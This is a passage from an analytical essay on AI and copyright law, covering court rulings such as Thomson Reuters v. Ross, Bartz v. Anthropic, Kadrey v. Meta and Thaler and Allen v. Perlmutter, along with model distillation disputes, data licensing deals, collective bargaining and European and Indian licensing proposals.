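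### Whether anyone can own a summary of the law

The most serious criticism of the ruling concerns originality. The Authors Alliance, a group for writers who want their work to circulate widely, supported Ross. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (February 2025), the group argued that the headnotes mostly copied judicial opinions word for word, with some basic paraphrasing. It relied on the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect a statement of a fact or idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. Without the doctrine, whoever wrote the statement first would in practice own the fact.

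The home-office rule shows why the doctrine exists. Replacing "regularly and exclusively" with "often and solely" might change the legal meaning, so careful writers all end up with nearly the same sentence. If the first accountant to publish that sentence owned it, others would risk a lawsuit whenever they explained the law accurately.

Bibas had replied that there are many ways to express a point of law. The Authors Alliance thinks this misunderstands merger, since nearly any sentence can be reworded. After the appeal, its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argued that the new ruling "gets merger wrong" too and "does a disservice to fair use".

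Ross made a similar argument from Feist. In 1998 another appeals court found that West, the publisher of Westlaw, showed too little creativity in its case reports, and compared them to the telephone directory. According to Practice Source's *ROSS is Boss Says Amicus Filing*, Ross contended that industry conventions also dictated the headnotes, because the editors had instructions to follow the courts' language as closely as possible.

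These are good arguments against protecting a headnote that merely repeats the court. Bibas was willing to protect even those headnotes because he thought that choosing which part of an opinion to copy was creative, as Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains. But the Third Circuit left the question open, since none of the 2,243 headnotes was a word-for-word copy. The arguments are weaker against those headnotes. Their wording differed from the opinions, so there were at least two ways to make each point, and an editor who can choose which facts to include has more freedom than one stating a one-line rule. The Authors Alliance is probably right that the shortest headnotes deserve little or no protection, but that would not necessarily have been enough for Ross to win.

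### What Ross means for chatbots

The Third Circuit stressed that it was not deciding a case about generative AI. In *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, published before the hearing, Jahner (2026) listed other differences from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: legal summaries are less creative than novels, and Ross competed more directly with the company it copied.

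Lawyers nevertheless expect other parties to test the court's reasoning almost immediately in pending cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Kevin Madigan (2026), who writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, takes their side in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. But the ruling does give them a useful argument, because a developer can no longer assume that a court will treat training as a new purpose in itself. The court may look at what the finished product is for.

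A chatbot's purpose is much harder to define than Ross's. When ChatGPT explains the home-office rule to the illustrator, it does the same job as the accountant's 2014 post, and a judge who compared the two could find their purposes nearly identical. But ChatGPT also writes computer code and wedding speeches, and a judge who described its purpose as producing all kinds of text would find little resemblance to a tax blog. More specialised products look more like Ross, so a company that trained a tax chatbot on tax guides would have more reason to worry than one that included the same guides in a general model's training data.

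A chatbot's ability to write new text could help or hurt its developer in court. Courts usually favour uses that lead to new expression, and Ross's program produced none. But Ross's customers saw only public court opinions, while a chatbot can write an explanation that replaces the one it learned from.

### Bartz and Kadrey on learning from books

Two federal judges in San Francisco had already ruled on generative AI in June 2025, within two days of each other. Judge William Alsup's case, Bartz v. Anthropic, concerned Claude, and Judge Vince Chhabria's, Kadrey v. Meta, concerned Llama, Meta's family of language models. Both judges found the use of books for training highly transformative, and neither had evidence that customers were getting substantial copies of the plaintiffs' books from the models, but they disagreed on almost every other important question.

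Alsup compared Claude to a reader who wants to become a writer. People read books, remember them and draw on them for the rest of their lives, and nobody expects them to pay each time. The authors complained that Claude would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup answered that they might as well complain about "training schoolchildren to write well", which would also create competitors. In his view, copyright doesn't protect authors against that kind of competition.

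Chhabria thought the comparison ignored what makes AI different. A teacher who uses a novel in class may help a few children become novelists many years later, whereas one person with a language model can produce an enormous number of books almost at once, with very little effort. He considered this difference more important than whether a model learns as people do.

Chhabria therefore took seriously a theory called market dilution. Suppose a spy novelist usually sells 5,000 copies of each book, and her sales fall to 3,000 after thousands of machine-written spy novels appear online. None copies her plot or sentences, so she can't sue over any of them. Under the dilution theory, she can still cite the 2,000 lost sales as a reason that copying her book for training was unfair. Chhabria expected that readers would still want a famous author's books, but that a flood of cheap novels might stop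 the next Agatha Christie from being noticed.

The theory is difficult to apply in practice because the novelist would need evidence that machine-written books caused the fall in sales. She would presumably also have to show that the model could not have written equally good books if trained only on out-of-copyright works. Otherwise, the harm would come from AI in general and not from the copying.

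The 13 authors who sued Meta had hardly any such evidence, and Chhabria ruled for Meta. He said he did so because "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments" and had not gathered evidence for a better one, not because Meta's training was lawful in general. He thought that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many cases. His opinion about future cases doesn't bind other judges, but authors could learn from it what evidence to look for.

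Chhabria and Alsup both rejected the authors' claim that they were harmed by losing the fees developers would otherwise have paid to train on their books, a result that hurts data creators. Chhabria found the argument circular, because a lost fee counts as harm only if the author had a right to charge it, and that right depends on whether training is fair use. But Bibas, in the Ross case, had counted harm to a potential market for AI training data. If his approach prevailed, many authors could show market harm without proving that they had lost any readers, particularly now that some developers pay for licences.

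The judges also treated piracy differently. Anthropic and Meta had both downloaded books from pirate libraries. Alsup considered Anthropic's permanent collection separately from training, since Anthropic had kept copies even after deciding not to train on them. He found that Anthropic had no right to build the collection from pirated copies when it could have bought the books. Chhabria considered Meta's downloads together with the training they were for, so the piracy was not decisive. He left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated files with others while downloading them.

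| | Ross | Bartz | Kadrey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Legal search tool | Claude | Llama |
| Source of copies | Headnotes, through contractors | Bought and pirated books | Pirated books |
| Purpose | Much the same as Westlaw's | Highly transformative | Highly transformative |
| Market harm | Direct competition with Westlaw | None that the judge would count | Dilution possible but not proved |
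| Result | Not fair use | Training fair, pirated library not | Fair use on the evidence given |

### The price of a pirated book

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over its library of more than seven million pirated copies, and he allowed authors and publishers to sue as a class. Statutory damages start at $750 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, and the court gave the settlement final approval in 2026.

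The settlement provides roughly $3,100 for each of about 482,000 works, before lawyers' fees and other costs. Authors and publishers of most trade and university press books split the money equally by default, which gives the author about $1,550 per work before those deductions. Money for educational books can be split differently because their contracts vary more.

The law on damages explains this price much better than any theory of contribution. Anthropic would have owed about $362 million for these works at the minimum rate and about $72 billion at the maximum, enough to threaten the company's survival at the time. The settlement was about four times the minimum and 2 per cent of the maximum. By settling, both sides avoided the uncertainty over where in that range a jury would set damages and whether the class would survive an appeal.

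Every eligible title brings in the same amount, regardless of its length or how often, if ever, Anthropic used it to train a model. If the payment were for improving Claude, it would depend on each book's length and usefulness.

The amount is also probably far higher than a contribution-based method would produce. A 100,000-word book contains roughly 133,000 tokens. If a developer divided $200 million a year equally among ten trillion training tokens, the book would earn about $2.70 a year and take more than 1,100 years to earn $3,100. A book's contribution might be no larger if measured by its effect on test scores. Meta argued in Kadrey that one book changed its model's performance by less than 0.06 per cent, which it described as noise.

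Anthropic could have avoided the payment by buying the books. It did buy millions of printed books, which it cut from their bindings, scanned and threw away, and Alsup ruled that this was fair use. If second-hand copies cost $15 each, all 482,000 works would have cost about $7 million. Authors normally receive nothing when a used copy is resold. A developer that follows Alsup's ruling may therefore have to pay only for one copy of each book it trains on, however much it earns from the model.

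The rules on who could claim also had little to do with contribution. A book needed a standard identification number and a timely copyright registration to qualify. Many of the seven million files were duplicates, and many other books did not meet these requirements. Bloggers and forum members were never in the class, because the case was about pirated books. The settlement covered only Anthropic's past conduct and gave the company no licence to train on the books in future. Authors kept the right to sue over anything Claude writes.

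### Newspapers, songs and the government's view

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Its case avoids some weaknesses of the book authors' claims. The newspaper gave examples of ChatGPT reproducing long passages of its articles almost word for word, and argued that people who get the news from a chatbot have less reason to subscribe. OpenAI replied that the Times had used misleading prompts to obtain the copies, and that such copying was a rare fault.

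In the spring of 2025, Judge Sidney Stein in New York allowed the main copyright claims to continue without deciding whether training was fair use. He also took charge of similar suits by other newspapers and authors, which courts had combined with the Times's case to avoid duplicating work.

The reasoning in Ross could help the Times if the paper can show that ChatGPT serves the same purpose as its articles and replaces them. The market dilution argument could help too, since a model that summarises current events may harm a newspaper more quickly than a novelist. But the Times has no copyright in the events it reports. If a chatbot describes yesterday's election result in its own words, Feist protects the developer much as it protected the company that copied telephone numbers.

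The US government has filed in support of fair use in the case, but it is not a party and Stein doesn't have to accept its view. It also has its own reasons to favour developers. In July 2025 President Trump said that an AI programme could not succeed if developers had to pay for every article and book, which is an argument about national competition more than about the four factors. Ross had similarly pointed the Third Circuit to a Justice Department statement, and Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The court ruled for Thomson Reuters.

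In Concord v. Anthropic, music publishers sued over song lyrics, and the circular argument about licence fees affected the case long before trial. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused to stop Anthropic from training on the publishers' lyrics while the case continued. The publishers said that unlicensed training was damaging the market for licences. Lee answered that they were in effect asking her to define that market before anyone had decided whether developers needed a licence. Anthropic had by then agreed to maintain safeguards that stop Claude from reproducing the lyrics.

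### How much the authors' work mattered

In Bartz, payment depended on how Anthropic got its copy of a book. Two novelists might have worked equally hard, and their books might have helped Claude equally, but if Anthropic bought one book and pirated the other, only the novelist whose book it pirated could receive a share of about $3,100.

In Ross, the editors' work gave Thomson Reuters something to protect, but Ross's purpose and its competition with Westlaw decided whether the copying was fair. If Ross had used the same headnotes to train a program that corrects lawyers' grammar, the editors would have done just as much work, but Ross would have had a much better defence. The judges' focus at the June 2026 hearing was consistent with this. *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reports that the judges spent much of the time on whether Ross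 had built a substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* says the judges seemed to doubt that a system with the same function as the original could be fair use.

The Third Circuit's remark about "ease" sounds most like a labour argument. Ross saved effort by using other people's work, much like the man Locke condemned for wanting the benefit of another's pains. But Feist also saved effort by copying Rural's listings, and the Supreme Court allowed it. Saving effort by using someone else's work is unlawful only if copyright protects the copied material and the use is not fair.

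Chhabria came closer than the other judges to saying that developers should share their gains. He expected AI products to earn billions or even trillions of dollars, and thought that if developers needed protected works, they would find a way to pay for them. His argument for payment was that competition from machines could remove people's incentive to write. That supports paying writers to encourage future work, but not to reward past work. It also doesn't match the rules on who can sue, because a spy novelist whose books Meta never copied could lose as many sales as one whose books it did copy, but would have no claim.

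Even when a court protects creative work, the money may not go to the person who did it. Thomson Reuters owns the headnotes, so Ross would pay any damages to the company, not to the editors who wrote the headnotes. The lawyers who wrote the 25,000 memos have no part in the dispute over who should be paid, although Ross's program learned directly from their work.

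## Who owns a model's output in law

Who owns a model's output is a separate question from whether the model was trained lawfully. If a court ruled that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT unlawfully, OpenAI might have to pay damages, but the people who sued would not become the owners of what ChatGPT writes. If the illustrator in Ohio makes a picture with an AI model, she can stop other people from selling it in the United States only to the extent that the law treats her as its author.

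### Whether a machine can be an author

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler argued that a machine could be the author of its output. In 2018 he applied to register copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the only author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case a year later, according to *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026).

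The appeals court relied on the wording of the Copyright Act, under which copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and some rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children. The court held that the Act as a whole is best read as "making humanity a necessary condition for authorship", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Human Authorship Requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The Act also counts companies as authors when their staff write something, but the court answered that a human being must still have created the work.

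Other courts had already refused to recognise a monkey that took photographs, or the natural forces that shaped a wildflower garden, as authors. Another case concerned a book that its publishers attributed to celestial beings. The court required some human creativity and found it in the people who chose the questions and arranged the beings' answers. Those people received rights in the arrangement, similar to the rights some users of AI now get.

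The case for giving copyright to the model is weak. Copyright exists mainly to encourage people to create, and ChatGPT would write the same answer with or without it. Someone who thinks AI systems have interests of their own might want to give them credit, but a system that is not a legal person can't own a copyright or sue. Thaler wanted the copyright for himself, as the machine's owner, so in practice his theory would have helped the owners of capital.

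Thaler also argued that he was the author because he built the machine, but the court held that he had raised this too late, as Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI ‘Author’ Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025) reports. The ruling therefore leaves room for human claims. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* expects it to have little practical effect, because an applicant can name the person who "created, operated, or used" the AI as the author, though that person must still have contributed enough.

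### How much a user has to contribute

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concluded that existing law could settle whether work made with AI can be copyrighted. People keep their copyright when they use AI as an aid, but material that the AI generates by itself has none. Between these extremes, the Office looks at how much a person controlled the expression, meaning the particular words, shapes and colours rather than the idea behind them. It found that, with the technology then available, prompts alone did not give users enough control.

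The US Copyright Office illustrated this with a picture of a cat in a robe. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the machine supplied the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, as well as a human hand, none of which the prompt had specified.

Suppose the illustrator wants a picture of a bakery at dawn. The table shows roughly what she would own under the Office's approach.

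| What she does | What she would probably own |
|---|---|
| Types one prompt and keeps the result | Nothing |
| Types 600 prompts and picks the best result | Nothing |
| Removes a stray finger and brightens the sky slightly | Nothing, because the edits are too small |
| Paints a new baker over the machine's one | The new baker |
| Arranges 20 generated pictures around a story she wrote | The story and the arrangement, but no single picture |
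| Has the model colour her own ink drawing | Her drawing, as far as it is still visible |

The fifth row follows the Office's decision on *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kristina Kashtanova with images made by the image generator Midjourney. The Office registered the text and the arrangement but not the images. Kashtanova had edited some of the images, but the Office found the edits too "minor and imperceptible" to qualify for copyright, according to JD Supra, a publisher of law firm articles. A competitor could therefore copy a single generated image without infringing the copyright, but not the whole comic.

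An artist can also obtain this limited protection within a single image. ArentFox Schiff's *Navigating the Intersection of AI and Copyright* describes an image whose maker repeatedly regenerated small areas and added generated elements such as a third eye and melted cheese. Its copyright registration covers the selection and arrangement of these parts, but not the parts themselves.

Editing a model's text may not give the editor copyright in the wording. The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works* reports that a writer named Shupe produced a book with ChatGPT and, according to Shupe's lawyer, adjusted "almost every line in some way". The U.S. Copyright Office still registered only the selection and arrangement of the text. This seems harsh if the lawyer's description was accurate, because a human editor who rewrote most of a public-domain book would normally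 own the new wording.

Schliep (2026), in *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works*, reports that the Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI material by January 2025 and more than 6,000 by April 2026. Applicants must disclose any substantial AI-generated part and exclude it from their claim.

### Allen v. Perlmutter

Jason Allen is challenging this approach in a federal court in Colorado. In 2022 he used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture that won a state art competition. He entered prompts at least 624 times, chose one of the results, edited it in Photoshop and enlarged it. He refused to show the Office his prompts, saying this could be like explaining a magic trick. He also turned down the Office's offer to register his own changes if he excluded the Midjourney image.

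In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government argues that Allen supplied ideas and Midjourney supplied the expression. It points out that the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve very different pitchers. Midjourney warned in its instructions that a user who asks for a party with "no cake" will probably get an image with a cake. The government also compares Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, may work hard on the instructions, and rejects several versions before accepting one, but does not paint any of them.

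Allen's 624 attempts at the picture don't support his copyright claim, because the Supreme Court rejected effort as a basis for copyright in Feist. The government argues that they count against him, since someone who controlled the picture would not have needed so many.

Allen replies that photographers own lucky photographs even though they don't control everything in front of the camera. He also cites a 1951 decision in which a court suggested that an engraver could claim a variation caused by bad eyesight or a clap of thunder. The government answers that the engraver would be adopting an accident in his own work, while Allen wants to adopt something a machine made. It adds that a photographer's copyright doesn't cover every element of the photograph.

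The government has the stronger argument about the 2022 version of Midjourney. The government's comparison with a commissioned painting is imperfect, though, because a painter would own the copyright if the collector didn't, whereas no one owns the copyright in the Midjourney picture if Allen doesn't. That outcome isn't absurd, since old novels have no copyright owner either, but it means the court is not choosing between Allen and a more deserving author.

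The case may have little bearing on current models. The government concedes that the case does not concern the models released since early 2025 that can revise an image on request. If the illustrator tells such a model to move the baker to the left and make the apron green, and it changes nothing else, she has much more control than Allen had. The argument about randomness is then weak, though the government could still say that she is only giving instructions.

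Both sides have filed their arguments. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) expects the ruling to be the first to directly address how much human direction is enough for copyright. The Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*, a timeline of the case, listed no decision at the end of August 2026. If Allen wins, the court will probably tell the Office to reconsider rather than order it to register the picture.

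Ankit Sahni may have a stronger case. He photographed a sunset over a building and used an AI program to redraw it in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. After the Office refused to register the result, he sued in California in May 2026. IP & Media Law Updates asks what he could be expected to exclude, since the photograph and the choice of style were both his. He would probably have to exclude the brushwork, because a style is only an idea and the program placed each stroke. But he should at least be able to claim whatever remains visible of his photograph.

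### Britain and China

Since 1988, British law has protected works with no human author. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author of a computer-generated work. Protection lasts 50 years from the end of the year the work was made. This rule is closer than American law to the view that output is a return on investment, because a person can make arrangements without expressing anything.

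It is unclear whether the user or the developer makes these arrangements for a chatbot. In a 2006 case about a computer pool game, an English judge held that the programmer, not the player, was the author of the images on the screen. OpenAI could cite this case, but the illustrator could reply that a prompt determines much more of the result than a pool shot does. Either claim could also fail because British courts usually require a work to reflect its author's own creative choices, and a work without a human author may be unable to meet that test.

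In a December 2024 consultation, the British government said it preferred to abolish the protection unless respondents showed that it was useful. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 left section 9(3) unchanged, so abolition would require further legislation.

A Chinese court has accepted roughly what Allen is asking for. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for Li, who had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a portrait of a young woman. Li chose about 150 prompt terms, adjusted the settings and refined the result. A blogger then used the picture without permission. The court held that Li's choices reflected his own intellectual effort and compared the software to a camera. It ordered the blogger to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

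The Beijing court did not treat the model as an author, and it rejected the idea that the model's designers had created this picture. Its decision doesn't guarantee protection in China for every image generated from prompts. A court in Zhangjiagang later refused to protect Midjourney pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs, partly because the designer could not show how original choices had shaped them. Allen preferred not to reveal his process, but a Chinese user who wants copyright would benefit from keeping a record of theirs.

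### Why the other contributors have no title

In Allen, the Copyright Office found that "outside forces" such as Midjourney's training data and random noise determined most of the picture's expression. If Allen is not the author because the expression came partly from the training data, the artists whose work is in that data might at first seem to have a better claim.

Under American law, artists whose work was used to train a model do not co-own its output. Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions into a single work, and an artist who posted a drawing in 2014 had no such intention towards a picture that Jason Allen made with Midjourney in 2022. An artist can sue if an output copies recognisable, protected parts of their drawing, but that claim rests on owning the drawing, and winning would not make the artist the owner of the rest of the output. If the model only learned from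 the artist how to shade a face, the artist has no claim to the output.

Annotators are in much the same position. An accountant who taught a model to include the word "exclusively" did not write the illustrator's tax answer, and annotators' contracts usually give the client the rights to anything they do write. Engineers' code normally belongs to their employer, and owning a program does not by itself make the developer the author of its output. In the United States, the user therefore owns the output only to the extent that she shaped its expression, and nobody owns the rest. ChatGPT's reply about the home-office deduction almost certainly has no owner, because the illustrator only asked a question.

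### What developers' terms give to users

A developer's contract can't give the user a copyright that doesn't exist. Under OpenAI's standard terms, the user owns the output, and OpenAI assigns to the user all of its rights in it, "if any". Anthropic's terms do much the same. OpenAI thus promises the illustrator that it won't claim her tax answer, but she can't stop a stranger from copying it. OpenAI also warns that other users may receive similar answers, which she doesn't own.

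The same terms forbid customers to use outputs to develop competing models, so OpenAI keeps control over the use that most threatens its business while giving up a copyright that was probably worthless. The illustrator may sell her tax answer or put it in a book, but she may not use it to train a rival to ChatGPT. This is an odd kind of ownership, although contracts often limit what people can do with things they have bought.

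### Distillation and the charge of inconsistency

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but they object when competitors distill them. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled its models, and it repeated the complaint to a congressional committee in February 2026. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

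Critics found this hypocritical. If a model may learn from the accountant's 2014 post as a student would, DeepSeek's model should be free to learn from ChatGPT's explanation of the same rule. A competitor with a paid account has even paid OpenAI something for the answers, whereas the accountant received nothing.

The developers mainly reply that their customers agreed not to do this. Anthropic, which doesn't offer Claude in China, said the companies had evaded that restriction and broken its terms. It also warned that distilled models may lack safeguards against using AI to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

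The argument about fraud is strong. The accountant published the post for anyone to read, and a crawler that fetches it doesn't have to lie about who it is. But many websites have terms that forbid scraping. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for allegedly collecting its users' posts in breach of such terms, a claim Anthropic disputes. A developer that wants competitors to respect its terms has to explain why it may ignore a website's. It could say that a visitor who never opens an account hasn't agreed to any terms, which may be a good legal defence but is a weak moral argument.

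The safety argument doesn't depend on who owns the output, and would apply equally if DeepSeek had paid a fair price. Developers can also argue that they need to protect their investment, but novelists can make the same argument. Developers can therefore consistently object to fake accounts and unsafe copies, but it is much harder for them to maintain that training their models on other people's text is harmless while training on their models' output is theft.

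Their legal protection is also limited. A contract binds only the people who accept it, so if the illustrator posts her tax answer on a public forum, a rival that finds it there probably hasn't broken any agreement with OpenAI. In 2024 Judge Alsup, who later decided Bartz, dismissed a suit by the social network X to stop a company from copying users' public posts. He reasoned that X was trying to create a private copyright system for material it didn't own. OpenAI would have a better case over answers that a competitor obtained through the competitor's own OpenAI accounts, but it may have no more control over answers already on the open web than the accountant has over the 2014 post.

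## Licences, statutory royalties and levies for creators

Many owners of large collections of text, pictures or music have sold licences to developers without waiting for a court to decide how much control they have. The deals give some idea of what training data is worth to a buyer and who receives the money, though the companies usually keep the price secret.

### What developers pay now

Jia and colleagues compiled their list of 73 data deals, dating from 2016 to 2025, from public announcements and filings. They warn that it leans towards large, English-language and American agreements and misses private ones. News was the largest category, with 26 deals, and OpenAI was the buyer in 24. Four entries are disputes, such as The New York Times's suit against OpenAI, which leaves 69 agreements.

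No amount is public for 57 of the deals. Fifteen deals add up to $677.3 million, and the only other public price is $2,500 per book for HarperCollins's authors. The $677.3 million includes all five years of OpenAI's $250 million agreement with News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, but only one year of Google's $60 million annual payment to Reddit, so it is not an annual figure.

Only six deals mention sharing revenue with the people who made the data. That count is probably too high, because two of the six, with the search chatbot Perplexity and with ProRata, share revenue with news publishers, who may not pass it on to reporters. The other four pay HarperCollins authors, voice actors, musicians, and people who upload pictures to Adobe's image library.

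Reddit had signed data licences worth $203 million by early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Someone who answered tax questions there in 2014 had accepted terms that let Reddit reuse the answers, so Reddit could sell them. News Corp likewise has no general duty to share its $250 million with its reporters, but it did pay them to write the articles.

Creators may get slightly more than the list suggests, since a deal can lead to payments not mentioned in its announcement. The picture library Shutterstock has a fund for contributors whose images it licenses for training, and the French newspaper Le Monde agreed to give its journalists a quarter of what it earns from AI licences.

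Later deals also went mainly to owners of large collections. Amazon reportedly pays The New York Times between $20 million and $25 million a year. In late 2025 Universal Music settled its lawsuit against the AI song generator Udio, and Warner Music settled with Udio's competitor Suno. Both record companies agreed to license music and said artists could choose whether to take part.

That choice matters because artists and their record labels may want different things. In the volume edited by Lutes, economists suggest that a recording artist may care more about control over the work and a label more about money. They also expect negotiation to work well when a model learns from a few identifiable sources, as a script-writing tool trained on one television show does. Negotiation is harder for a general chatbot, because its developer can sign a deal with News Corp but could hardly negotiate with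 every accountant who has a blog.

### Bargaining as a group

Small writers would have more bargaining power if they negotiated together, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing on prices. If a thousand accountants with blogs agree not to license a post for less than $100, they may be fixing prices, even if the buyer is as large as OpenAI. Employees can bargain together through a union, but freelance writers and bloggers usually don't count as employees.

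RadicalxChange wants Congress to create an antitrust exception that would let qualifying groups of rights holders form joint bodies and negotiate with large AI developers. If the talks stalled, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. The precedent is the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922, which lets farmers sell through cooperatives. A dairy farmer whose milk will spoil in a few days can't hold out against the only processing plant nearby, but a cooperative of 500 farmers can, because the plant would have to close without their milk.

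The comparison works well for new material. If every newspaper in a state refused to license its reporting, a chatbot would have trouble answering questions about yesterday's council meeting there. The comparison works less well for old blog posts, because developers already have them.

Antitrust law is also less of an obstacle than it first appears. The American music societies ASCAP and BMI each license millions of songs as a bundle, and in 1979 the Supreme Court held that these blanket licences are not automatically illegal, partly because songwriters remained free to make their own deals. Writers could probably set up something similar now, but they would risk an expensive lawsuit, and RadicalxChange concedes that the law's only effect may be to make people too nervous to organise.

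The Trump administration has taken up part of the idea. According to RadicalxChange, the administration's National AI Legislative Framework urges Congress to let rights holders negotiate together without breaking antitrust law. But when the administration published the framework in March 2026, it also took the view that training on copyrighted material is lawful, though it wanted to leave that question to the courts. It said that legislation on joint bargaining should not settle when a developer needs a licence.

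This could make the exception nearly useless. If training on public web pages is fair use, a developer can listen to the accountants and still refuse to pay. RadicalxChange argues that its plan would work even if the fair use question stays unsettled, but I doubt it, at least for pages developers can already read. An arbitrator asked to price something the developer may use for free has good reason to set the price at zero, unless Congress says otherwise.

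Congress hasn't passed even a narrower version, the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which would let news publishers bargain jointly with large platforms. The Senate Judiciary Committee has repeatedly approved the bill with support from both parties, but the full Senate has never voted on it.

### When European law requires a licence

In November 2025 a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers. OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, and simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce them. The court treated both the lyrics stored in the models' weights and the lyrics in ChatGPT's replies as copies that needed a licence, and held OpenAI liable for damages. OpenAI appealed.

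The European Union has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material to find patterns. The Munich court held that it doesn't cover memorised lyrics, since storing a song is not the same as analysing it. This reasoning supports payment for text that a model can reproduce, but gives little support for paying the accountant, whose post only helped a model to learn a tax rule.

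A week earlier, the High Court in London had mostly ruled against Getty Images, a picture agency, in its case against Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about training during the trial because it couldn't show that the training took place in Britain. It still argued that the model was an unlawful copy of its pictures, but the judge, Joanna Smith, held that weights which don't store any pictures are not a copy of them. Getty later received permission to appeal that ruling. It won only a small part of its trade mark claim, over images that contained its watermark.

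The rulings are partly consistent, because the Munich court had word-for-word lyrics as evidence that the works were inside the model. But the London case exposed a serious problem for any duty to pay for training. A developer can train in a country that requires no licence and then sell the model in one that does.

The first case about generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice concerns Like Company, a Hungarian publisher that says Google used its news articles both to train the Gemini models and to answer users' questions. Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court on the case on November 3 (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). Szpunar thinks a chatbot that looks up articles infringes the publisher's rights if it gets around measures that block scraping, or if its answer keeps so much of the article's expression that readers no longer need the original (Schrepel, 2026, *The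 first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*). A ruling on these lines could force Google to pay fees, according to Kitson (2026, *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*).

Szpunar's view on training was much less favourable to publishers. He considered the question hypothetical because nothing showed that Like Company's articles were in Gemini's training data, but he gave a provisional answer. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that he thinks the text and data mining exception usually covers training if the developer has lawful access and avoids obvious pirate sites. Rights holders can opt out of the exception, so on this view a publisher can sell permission for training only after opting out. The Court often follows such advice but doesn't have to, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot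 outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation.

*TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025), a post on the copyright blog IPKat, argues for a narrower exception for text and data mining (TDM). Under international rules, a copyright exception may not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and the post points out that this includes markets that are still emerging. Since developers already buy licences, free training could take sales from such a market. This is close to the argument Judge Chhabria found circular in the case against Meta, but the international rule gives it more support in Europe.

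Szpunar expects his approach to leave publishers "in a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need news to answer questions about it. Schrepel disagrees. Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may also disappear from search results, as Szpunar acknowledges. If one publisher refuses, Gemini can usually find the story elsewhere. Schrepel adds that five competition authorities have examined this market since 2020, and Szpunar cites none of them. I find Schrepel's objection convincing for a small publisher such as Like Company, but less so for a newspaper with exclusive reporting or a large group of publishers.

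Governments can help the weaker side in licensing negotiations. In May 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union largely accepted an Italian system in which a regulator determines fair compensation when publishers and platforms can't agree. The court's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) describes a similar Belgian system, under which platforms must give publishers the information they need to work out a price. Szpunar accepts this in principle, as long as both sides remain free not to sign. That freedom limits how much the procedure can help a publisher whose content Google doesn't need.

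### India's compulsory licence

A statutory licence avoids the bargaining problem by letting developers use work without permission at a price set by public procedure. India has the most detailed proposal. Mondaq's *Mandatory blanket licence for AI training* reports that in December 2025 a government committee recommended a mandatory blanket licence covering all protected works a developer has lawfully accessed.

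Under the Indian DPIIT committee's proposal, publishers could not opt out. A non-profit body would collect royalties for both members and non-members, according to LexisNexis' *DPIIT committee on AI and copyright suggests compromise position on data mining* (2025). Convergence Now's *Is India About to Make AI Pay for Copyrighted Content?* gives the body's provisional name as the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT). Developers would pay only once a product became commercial. The royalty would be a percentage of worldwide revenue, and a government-appointed committee would set the rate.

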